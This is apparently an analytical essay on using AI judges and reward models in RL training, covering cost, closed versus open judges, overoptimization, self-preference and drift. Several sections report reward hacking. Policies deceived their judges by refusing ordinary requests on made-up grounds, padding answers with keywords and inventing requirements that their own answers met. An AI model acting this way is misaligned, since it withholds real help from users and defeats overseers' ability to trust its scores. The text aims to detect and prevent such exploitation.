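The paper calls even the weakest rubric method significantly better than a reference answer alone, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Combining a rubric with expert knowledge gave the best result, which suggests that the judge still needs a source for the standard it applies. A fixed list of general criteria also did worse than criteria written for each prompt, so the trainer needs a rubric for every prompt.

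GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded the policies in the main experiments, which may favour the rubric method. This is less of a concern for the relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, because its science questions are multiple-choice. More importantly, none of the comparisons includes a reward model trained on preferences, so the experiments show that rubrics improve a general judge, but not that they can replace a trained one.

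Liu and colleagues made that comparison. They had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt and gave the rubrics to Qwen3-14B, whose alpha rose from 41.73 to 60.90. Fine-tuning without rubrics raised it to 87.82, and fine-tuning with them raised it to 89.72. Although the oracle had written the rubrics, they alone produced only about 42% of the gain from fine-tuning without them. Some of the remaining gap may again reflect differences in scale, which a judge does not learn from a list of criteria. For a judge of this size, rubrics partly substituted for training and added little after it.

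### When training pays for itself

A trained reward model has a fixed cost F, for labels and computing, and then costs c_r per judgement. A general judge has no such fixed cost and costs c_j per judgement. After n judgements, the totals are F + n × c_r and n × c_j, which are equal when

n = F / (c_j − c_r)

Prices differ between vendors and change often, so this example assumes round numbers. If a closed judge costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million it writes, and it reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 to score one answer, then c_j is $0.003. If a small reward model scores five answers per second on a GPU rented for $2 an hour, it scores 18,000 answers an hour, so c_r is about $0.0001.

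The training in Liu and colleagues' experiment gives a realistic size for the fixed cost, F. One pass through the 164,000 labels took about ten hours on eight GPUs, and the judges that answered without reasoning needed one or two passes. Two passes take 160 GPU hours and cost $320. If the closed judge supplies the labels at $0.003 each, they cost $492, and F is $812. If people supply them at $0.67 each, as Lee and colleagues estimate, F is about $110,200.

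| Labels from | Closed judge's method | F | c_j | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed judge | Scores each answer separately | $812 | $0.003 | 280,000 judgements |
| Closed judge | Ranks eight answers per call | $812 | $0.00125 | 706,000 judgements |
| People | Scores each answer separately | $110,200 | $0.003 | 38 million judgements |

The ranking judge costs less per answer because it reads the prompt and instructions, assumed to take 500 tokens, once for all eight answers and writes only one reply. A run with 100,000 prompts and eight answers to each needs 800,000 judgements. A reward model trained on labels from the closed judge recovers its cost within that run, though only just if the alternative is ranking. With the same number of human labels, recovering the cost would take about 47 such runs. Human labels do not save money at this scale, so a trainer who chooses them has to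 justify them by better judgements.

A more expensive judge lowers the break-even point, but only to a limit. If the judge also supplies the labels, its price raises F as well as c_j, so a reward model trained on 164,000 of those labels cannot break even before 164,000 judgements. The example also omits staff time. An extra week of an engineer's time, at $3,000, would add about a million judgements to the break-even point in the first row.

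The low value of c_r depends on the evaluator returning a score without writing out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues' most accurate Qwen3-8B scoring judge wrote an average of 982 tokens per verdict. During policy training, they ran their reasoning judges on 32 GPUs for about 120 hours, using as many GPUs for judging as for the policy. At $2 per GPU-hour, judging alone would cost $7,680.

Retraining can also cancel the saving. If the trainer has to replace the reward model after every 200,000 judgements, each replacement costs $812 but saves only $580 in judging. Continuing to train the old model on 50,000 new labels would cost about $250 at the same rates, so the trained evaluator would again be cheaper once its savings had covered the cost of the first version.

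## Whether the judge should be closed or run by the trainer

A trainer who wants a general judge can call a vendor's closed model or run an open-weight one. With a closed judge, the trainer can use the strongest models without supplying any hardware, while an open-weight judge stays available and unchanged for as long as the trainer keeps the files.

### The case for a closed judge

The main argument for paying for a strong judge is that a weak one can reward the policy for bad answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on factual questions with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the policy's answer, which it marks as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper warns that less capable judges may accept long wrong answers, which the policy then learns to write.

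A local judge also needs GPUs. *RLAR* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on eight H100 GPUs and used eight A100s only to run the reward models. Liu and colleagues gave half of their GPUs to reasoning judges. With a closed judge, a small team can use all its GPUs to train the policy.

Closed judges are also common in published work, which makes results easier to compare. For example, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o. The factual-question experiment took its grading template from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and used the same GPT-4o snapshot to assign rewards and to grade the SimpleQA test. The policy therefore trained towards the standard used in the test, but any error the judge makes in both places also raises the test score.

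### The case for holding the weights

*ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long expert tasks, lists three concerns about closed judges: the cost of large experiments, the privacy of data sent to outside servers, and unannounced updates. Privacy alone can rule out a closed judge. For example, a hospital that trains on patients' conversations may be unable to send them to a vendor.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) add in *JudgeArena* that closed weights make it hard to audit a judge's preference for its own answers. They note that open-weight judges have this bias too, but researchers can study it more closely. Researchers can run some tests on any judge, for example by padding a bad story with extra sentences and checking whether its score rises, but they need the weights for others, such as computing which words in the story most influenced the score.

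A trainer who has the judge's weights can also repeat an experiment years later, if the prompt, settings and software versions were also saved. JudgeArena, an open-source tool for running judges, saves this information with every run. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their use of GPT-4o limits reproducibility, so they repeated the experiment with PaliGemma 2.

A trainer who runs the judge can always read its probabilities, which Liu and colleagues needed for their probability-weighted scores. Coarser rewards produce ties. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of eight answers have a reward of 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Probability-weighted scores would break most ties of this kind, although some of the new differences would be noise.

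The judge's written reasoning is useful too. Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b as their preference oracle partly because they could read its reasoning, whereas vendors of closed models often return only a summary. The full reasoning helps a trainer see why a judge marked an answer down, though a model's stated reasons are not always what produced its verdict. Trainers can also use the reasoning to train a smaller judge.

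Closed models differ in how much control users have over them. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark has two default judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because its clearer versioning makes results more stable and reproducible. Other researchers can call the same dated snapshot, but only for as long as the vendor keeps it available.

### What open training recipes use

Even developers who value independence sometimes use a closed judge. *Typhoon-S* (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026) presents a training recipe for "sovereign" language models, whose developers must keep control of the weights, data and training methods. Its example is a Thai model that learns legal reasoning and local knowledge through a variant of GRPO. All its reinforcement learning experiments used GPT-5 nano, a small closed OpenAI model, as the judge.

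The developers' choice of GPT-5 nano as the judge is understandable given their budget, since the reinforcement learning stage was meant to take one day on four GPUs. In an earlier stage, they had a large open-weight model, Qwen3 235B, write answers and rate them, and they discarded answers rated below 7. Running a model that large as the judge during reinforcement learning would have needed much more hardware than the policy did. The developers own the finished Thai model, but they can't repeat its training exactly once GPT-5 nano is no longer available.

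*Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses an open reward model for all the rewards in its RLHF stage. The stated aims are to keep the stage reproducible and consistent with the recipe's use of open data. This choice limited what the policy could learn in that stage, because the developers left out prompts with complicated instructions and prompts for agents. The reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer to them met all the constraints. A stronger general judge, open or closed, might have handled some of these prompts.

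### How much capability an open judge gives up

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the earlier leading model.

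The average gap on the index was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Only the first reason matters for choosing a judge, because a trainer can't use an unreleased model.

The gap also matters only to a trainer who would otherwise pay for the best closed model. The closed judges in published experiments are often much weaker than that, as Epoch's scores for several models show:

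| Model | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | Closed | 129.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 137.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | Closed | 141.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 159.4 |

GPT-5 nano, the judge for the Thai model, scores about the same as gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o scores 22 points below Kimi K2.6, which is nearly three times the average gap between open and closed models. In these cases, the trainers gained convenience from a closed judge, but open-weight models at least as capable were available by early 2026.

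The index may also be a poor measure of how well a model judges. Most benchmarks test whether a model can produce a correct answer, whereas a judge has to agree with people about answers that may all be acceptable, without favouring answers for their length or position. Gemini 2.5 Pro is about 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the index, but Claude Opus 4 was the better judge in four of the six domains of RewardBench 2.

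The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. None of these figures estimates the lag in judging.

Lushtaku and colleagues compared open and closed judges directly, on pairs of answers to English prompts for which people had voted. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

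κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.17 means that the judge and the voters agree 58.5% of the time.

| Judge | Weights | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 0.17 | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Closed | 0.17 | $0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Open | 0.15 | $4.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 0.13 | $0.44 |
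| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | 0.11 | $0.36 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B, trained to judge | Open | 0.08 | $0.74 |

All the values are low, partly because the answers came from strong models of similar quality. When Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 English and French prompts themselves, they reached only 0.2. They write that the models did better, but no model in their table scored above 0.2. The best open-weight judge matched the best closed one at about half the price. But both closed judges are small, cheap models, so the comparison does not show how much a frontier model would add.

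*MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, also found little difference between an open-weight judge, QwQ-32B, and a closed one, GPT-4o. Their scores differed slightly, but they ranked the tested models consistently. GPT-4o's success rate, for example, was 30.27% when it judged itself and 31.38% when QwQ-32B judged it. This is an easier test of a judge than GRPO, because averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of the judge's errors, whereas GRPO uses its verdicts on eight similar answers to one prompt.

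### Labelling once with a closed judge

In canonical RLAIF, the trainer needs the closed judge only to label data. The trainer then fits a local reward model to those labels and can rerun it at any time. The reward model learns the judge's preferences, including its mistakes. The vendor's terms may prohibit this use of its model.

For some tasks, a closed model can write tests instead of labels. *Olmo 3* (2025) used test cases written by GPT-4.1 to check solutions to programming problems. A saved test case gives the same result every time and needs no further calls to GPT-4.1, but there is no equivalent test for the quality of a story.

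When the local evaluator becomes outdated, the trainer again depends on a closed judge to label the policy's newer answers. The original judge may no longer be available, and its successor could apply a different standard. An evaluator trained on labels from both would learn a mixture of the two standards. Saving a few hundred of the original judge's verdicts lets the trainer measure how far the successor disagrees with them before mixing the labels.

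Labels may also pass on less of the judge's standard than agreement figures suggest. Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of reasoning judge to match gpt-oss-120b. One kind first learned to imitate the oracle's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching its scores. The other had only the reinforcement learning. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100:

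| Judge | Reasoning and scores | Scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.94 | 85.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.34 | 85.99 |

The smaller judges differ by less than one point, but they had very different effects on the policies. Policies trained with the scores-only judges earned high rewards from those judges but not from gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with the other judges eventually earned high rewards from both their own judges and gpt-oss-120b, by learning to deceive them. Training on the oracle's reasoning thus gave the smaller judges more of the oracle's standard, including its weaknesses. A trainer whose closed judge returns scores without its full reasoning can build only scores-only judges.

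A local evaluator may also handle fewer kinds of task than the model that labelled its data. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested specialised judges, including Prometheus 2, an open-weight model fine-tuned for judging, and concluded that most are too limited to serve as general-purpose judges. A trainer who adds a new kind of task will therefore probably need new labels.

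### A panel of judges

A panel of models from different vendors makes the reward less dependent on any one of them. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) used four judges to grade four models on financial work. Averaged over the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.31, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.30 and GPT-5.5 scored 4.09. The open-weight model scored 0.94 points below GPT-5.5, and this broad gap held with every judge.

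The order of the three closed models depended on the judge. Two judges ranked Sonnet first, a Gemini judge ranked Opus first, and GPT-5.5 ranked itself first. The answers in a GRPO group tend to be as close in quality as these three models, so the choice of judge can easily change which answer gets the highest reward. Averaging over a panel of judges reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences but doesn't remove preferences they all share, such as one for long answers.

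Panels need a careful way to handle missing scores because judges differ in strictness. GPT-5.5 graded 0.7 points lower than Sonnet on average. Suppose three judges give each of eight equally good stories 4.3, and a stricter fourth judge gives each 3.6. Every story averages 4.125. If the fourth judge's call fails for one story and the trainer averages the remaining three scores, that story gets 4.3. GRPO then assigns it an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. To prevent this, the trainer can leave the fourth judge out for the whole group, or subtract each judge's average before combining the scores.

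With a panel of closed judges, the trainer still depends on vendors, but less on each one. If each of four vendors independently has a 10% chance of changing its model during a project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Each change affects only a quarter of the reward, but the trainer has to monitor four models and pay for four verdicts per answer.

A panel of open-weight judges avoids this problem but needs more hardware. *ExpertLongBench* found that combining open models brought their verdicts closer to GPT-4o's. The comparison treats GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, so it measures how well the panel can replace GPT-4o but cannot show whether the panel judges better than GPT-4o.

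### A local judge with outside audits

A trainer can also keep the closed model out of the rewards and use it only as a held-out judge. Grading 1,000 answers after every 100 steps of a 1,200-step run takes only 12,000 calls, while a local judge that scores 1,024 answers per step scores more than 1.2 million in total. If the vendor withdraws the closed model, training continues, and the trainer can regrade the saved answers with another model to keep earlier and later results comparable.

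An audit needs a different judge as well as different prompts. Rufus-Air tracked the reward on Arena-Hard v2 as an external diagnostic during training. New prompts can show that an improvement does not carry over to other requests. But if the same reward model scores both the training prompts and the new ones, its errors will look like progress on both.

A judge that was not used in training can still miss a policy's deception. Liu and colleagues did not use GPT-4.1 in training, yet it gave high scores to a policy that had learned to deceive its local judge. The researchers discovered the deception by reading the policy's answers. A closed model can therefore supplement human checks of a sample of answers, but a rise in its scores is not enough reason to skip those checks.

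## Whether a judge withstands being optimised against

A judge can do well on a fixed test set and still train a bad policy, because training pushes the policy towards answers that the judge overrates. Suppose a judge is right about 999 stories in 1,000, and its one mistake is to give top marks to a story that ends by praising itself. This flaw lowers its accuracy on the test set by only a tenth of a percentage point. In training, however, GRPO gives a high advantage to every self-praising story, so the policy writes more of them, until all its stories end this way and the judge is wrong about every one.

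*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a mild case of optimising against a judge, in which a program rewrote an AI agent's prompt to raise the judge's scores. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the program had the agent open every explanation with a fixed, meaningless passage full of them, and the scores rose. The judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

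Test accuracy can also understate how useful a judge is for training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, cites a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

### A gold judge in place of people

To measure how far a policy exploits its judge, researchers need a second, more trusted judgement of the same answers. Human ratings throughout training would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then trained the policy on a smaller model's scores, while the gold model scored the same answers for comparison.

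The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and α and β are constants. The formula puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, when the KL divergence is about 7.4. Larger reward models had nearly the same α but a smaller β. With β at 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and comes later, at a divergence of about 20. A better judge therefore lets the policy improve for longer, but in this formula the decline still comes eventually.

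A KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. At any given divergence, the score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier researchers found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

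### Policies that learned to deceive their judges

Liu and colleagues repeated this design with language models as judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the training judges were the Qwen3 models fine-tuned on its scores, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others, with up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned first. The researchers used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

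| Judge that supplied the rewards | Its own scores for the policy | Scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | Reach the maximum in most runs | Rise, then fall sharply |
| Fine-tuned, reasoning, 1.7B | Very high by the end | Peak higher, then fall less sharply |
| Fine-tuned, reasoning, 4B and 8B | Almost the maximum | Keep rising |
| Not fine-tuned, reasoning, 4B | Rise quickly | Improve only a little |

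Every policy trained on a judge without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges generally delayed it and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, with or without a rubric for each prompt. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy on that judge with four strengths of KL penalty, and the hacking occurred at every strength. The judges without reasoning agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on fixed test answers, so their test results did not predict the hacking.

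Policies trained on the larger reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, as rated by gpt-oss-120b. These judges seemed to solve the problem, but when the researchers read over 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that the policy had learned to deceive. It refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text designed to make the judge approve of the refusal. A user who asked for an essay would have received nothing useful, yet gpt-oss-120b rated such answers highly.

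Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge, gpt-oss-120b, to mark down answers crafted to win a high score, because they had seen similar tricks in preliminary runs. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this particular deception, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The deceptive Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's other part, which has difficult technical prompts.

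A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts. It too had learned to deceive, partly by inventing requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and penalised the other answer for missing them. Comparing answers within a group therefore did not prevent this deception. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models.

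### What this implies for an untrained frontier judge

Neither gpt-oss-120b nor GPT-4.1 had special training for this judging task, and both gave high ratings to useless answers from a policy that started from a much weaker model with 8 billion parameters. General ability therefore does not guarantee that a judge will resist deception.

But neither model supplied the rewards in training. The policy learned its deception from a small judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and the same deception also worked on GPT-4.1. No policy in the study trained directly on a frontier model's judgements. Such a policy might find the judge's weaknesses sooner, because every successful deception would earn a reward. But it would first have to write, by chance, a deceptive answer that the stronger judge accepts, and it might never do so.

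Qwen3-4B was the only judge without fine-tuning that supplied rewards. The policies trained on those rewards improved little when scored by gpt-oss-120b, even though Qwen3-4B's own scores for them rose quickly. This is a reason not to use a small general judge without fine-tuning, but it is little evidence about large ones. By 2026, the strongest closed models were also well ahead of GPT-4.1 and may be harder to fool.

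*Checking the Checkers* reports some evidence that stronger judges better resist being optimised against. In a medical experiment with rubrics, a weak judge credited the policy with meeting more criteria as training went on, and the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. However, this result only concerns errors in applying a given rubric, and a deceptive policy could also exploit what the rubric leaves out.

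### Penalising sharp rewards

A trainer can also change the training objective instead of the judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the idea that judges' errors often form sharp peaks in the reward. If a judge gives a wrong answer top marks only when it has some odd formatting, a slightly different answer loses most of the reward. A good answer usually stays good after small changes. The method therefore penalises steepness:

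objective = expected reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how quickly the expected reward changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, this one lets the policy move far from its starting model, provided it ends up where the reward is fairly flat. The penalty adds little computing time. In one set of runs, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

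The experiment with a general judge used school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read the problem, the correct answer and the policy's solution, and scored the solution's correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers measured true accuracy separately with a rule that checked the final answer. For comparison, they also trained policies with that rule as the reward.

| Training | 0.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule |
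|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, training with the judge's rewards reduced the larger policy's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Odd brackets and formatting tags misled the judge even though its prompt contained the correct answer. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and beat the KL penalty with both policies, but the judge's rewards still produced less accurate policies than the simple rule did. Each method was run only once with the larger policy.

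The KL penalty helped here but failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The two studies differ in their judges, tasks and lengths of training, so the comparison doesn't show when the penalty works. But in both, a policy trained without the penalty hacked a small judge.

The method's developers acknowledge that it can favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong. Liu and colleagues' deceptive answers may lie in such a region, since gpt-oss-120b accepted them on many different requests and under several versions of its prompt. If so, the gradient penalty might do little to discourage them, but neither study tested this.

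### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether a trainer could predict reward hacking before training starts. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw in the judge only if it sometimes writes an answer with that flaw and the judge accepts it. They multiplied the two rates to get the flaw's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

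Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them contain a claim to be correct but no working, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The exposure is about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. If the judge accepts another kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the policy writes it only 0.3% of the time, the exposure is about 0.7. The policy should exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the second would look worse in a test of the judge alone.

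Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy, seven judges and 14 known types of flawed answer. The policy naturally produced only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data at different rates before GRPO. The policy ended up exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in 6 of these runs, and the rate at which the policy produced each flaw identified it in 2.

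They also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they planted only two flaws, chosen so that one was more common and the other more acceptable to the judge. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first in all six. In the other four, a rule rejected one kind of bad answer to simulate the trainer fixing that flaw, and exposure predicted correctly in three. Fixing a flaw gave little protection, since in the two runs where the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited before, the policy began to exploit another only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

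All the exploitation happened on hard problems, because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.65, whereas if it accepts six, each has an advantage of only 0.58. A trick that fools the judge is therefore reinforced most strongly when few other answers in the group are accepted on merit. Trainers should watch for hacking especially on prompts that the policy can rarely answer well.

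Accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit a judge. Of two related judges, one was 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%, but the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run. Training a judge for the task did not always prevent this. The policy never exploited xVerify, a trained judge with half a billion parameters, but it did exploit other trained judges. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model from 2026, rejected nearly all of the 14 kinds of bad answer but accepted one meaningless kind on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, another general model from the same year, accepted none of the 14 kinds on more than 1.5% of problems.

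A trainer can measure exposure for a closed judge too, because this requires only samples from the policy and calls to the judge. But the method has to start from a list of suspected flaws, so it would miss a deception nobody had thought of. It also describes the policy at the start of training, while Liu and colleagues' policies took 700 to 1,000 steps to discover their deceptions. Lyu and colleagues' runs lasted 300 steps and used one small policy and planted flaws.

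*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the judge known biases so that researchers can see when a policy finds them. *Checking the Checkers* summarises results of this kind, in which policies exploited six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to find.

### Judges that favour their own kind

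A judge's scores can mislead a trainer even when the policy uses no elaborate trick. Many language models rate their own answers too highly, a bias called self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%, and removing the rubric did not reduce it.

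Self-preference is hard to separate from quality, because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this problem for families of related models. The bias is also not universal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) corrected for quality by subtracting human ratings of the same answers and found no significant preference for a judge's own family.

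In a GRPO group, the judge compares answers from one policy, so it can't favour its own answers. It can still favour the answers most similar to what it would have written. Training then moves the policy towards the judge's style, and a later evaluation by the same judge or a closely related model may reward this similarity as if it were quality.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts and trained a separate "student" model on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against one another. The leakage score for a pair of judges measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and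 GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 10 percentage points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this 20% and the corresponding figure for Gemini's student.

| What the judge has in common with the student's training | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| Another model of the judge's series wrote the answers | 8.9% |
| A model from the same vendor but another series wrote the answers | 2.8% |
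| The judge only chose between the student's answers, for DPO | 5.2% |

These figures come from students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The judges in the second row were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero even when the judges had written the training answers, so the effect varies by pair.

The DPO row is the closest to RLAIF because the model supplied preferences rather than answers. Its low score is reassuring, but DPO learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Li and colleagues did not test GRPO, which keeps pushing the policy towards whatever the judge rewards.

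The judges recognised their own students' answers at about chance level, so asking a judge whether an answer looks familiar won't reveal the bias. Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### Held-out judges and human readers

To avoid these biases, a trainer can grade the policy with a held-out judge from a different developer than the training judge. The held-out judge should also not be used to choose the judging prompt or the best checkpoint. Gao and colleagues found that just picking the highest-scoring of many answers can exploit a reward model. Picking the highest-scoring of many checkpoints applies similar but weaker pressure.

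Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of even a different kind of judge, Jev.

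Shared errors limit how much a panel of judges can improve on a single judge. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of bad answers, and the trainer counts an answer as good only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, 1 in 1,000 bad answers would pass. If all three make the same errors, 100 in 1,000 would pass, as many as with one judge.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Measured against human graders, the models scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Human graders score about as high against one another. The paper still treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth.

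The panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so it can detect when that judge misapplies the rubric, but not when the rubric itself rewards the wrong things. *Checking the Checkers* summarises results in which judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, even though a strong judge had supplied the rewards. A held-out evaluation therefore needs some judgements that do not use the training criteria.

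People also have to read some of the answers, because GPT-4.1, a held-out judge, missed the deception that Liu and colleagues found by reading. If 3% of a policy's answers are deceptive, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Someone has to read samples of the policy's outputs more than once during a run, because a policy can behave well for hundreds of steps before it finds a way to fool the judge. A sudden rise in the judge's scores, like the one after step 700 in Liu and colleagues' runs, is a good reason to read another sample before training continues.

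## Whether a closed judge stays the same

A trainer can send the same story to the same named judge in March and in June and get different scores because the judge has changed. This judge drift is easy to miss, because the vendor's service returns a valid score both times. It happens when the vendor assigns the judge's name to another model, changes how it serves the same model, or retires the model so that the trainer has to switch. Identical calls can also return different verdicts by chance, even minutes apart, so a trainer has to measure this random variation before concluding that the judge has changed.

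### How a vendor can change a judge

Many models have an alias, a name that the vendor can move to a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the model behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A snapshot avoids these changes because its name is supposed to stand for only one version. All nine vendors in their sample offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently stood for.

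Requesting a model by a versioned name does not always guarantee that the judge stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Google announced in its changelog a redirect from gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. A trainer who kept using the older name after the redirect would have received the newer model's judgements.

The vendor can also keep the same model but change how it runs, for example by storing the weights at lower precision, adding a safety filter or moving to different hardware. According to Facchini, OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that this can affect the output of an unchanged model. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Such a filter could make a judge refuse to score medical answers that it scored the week before.

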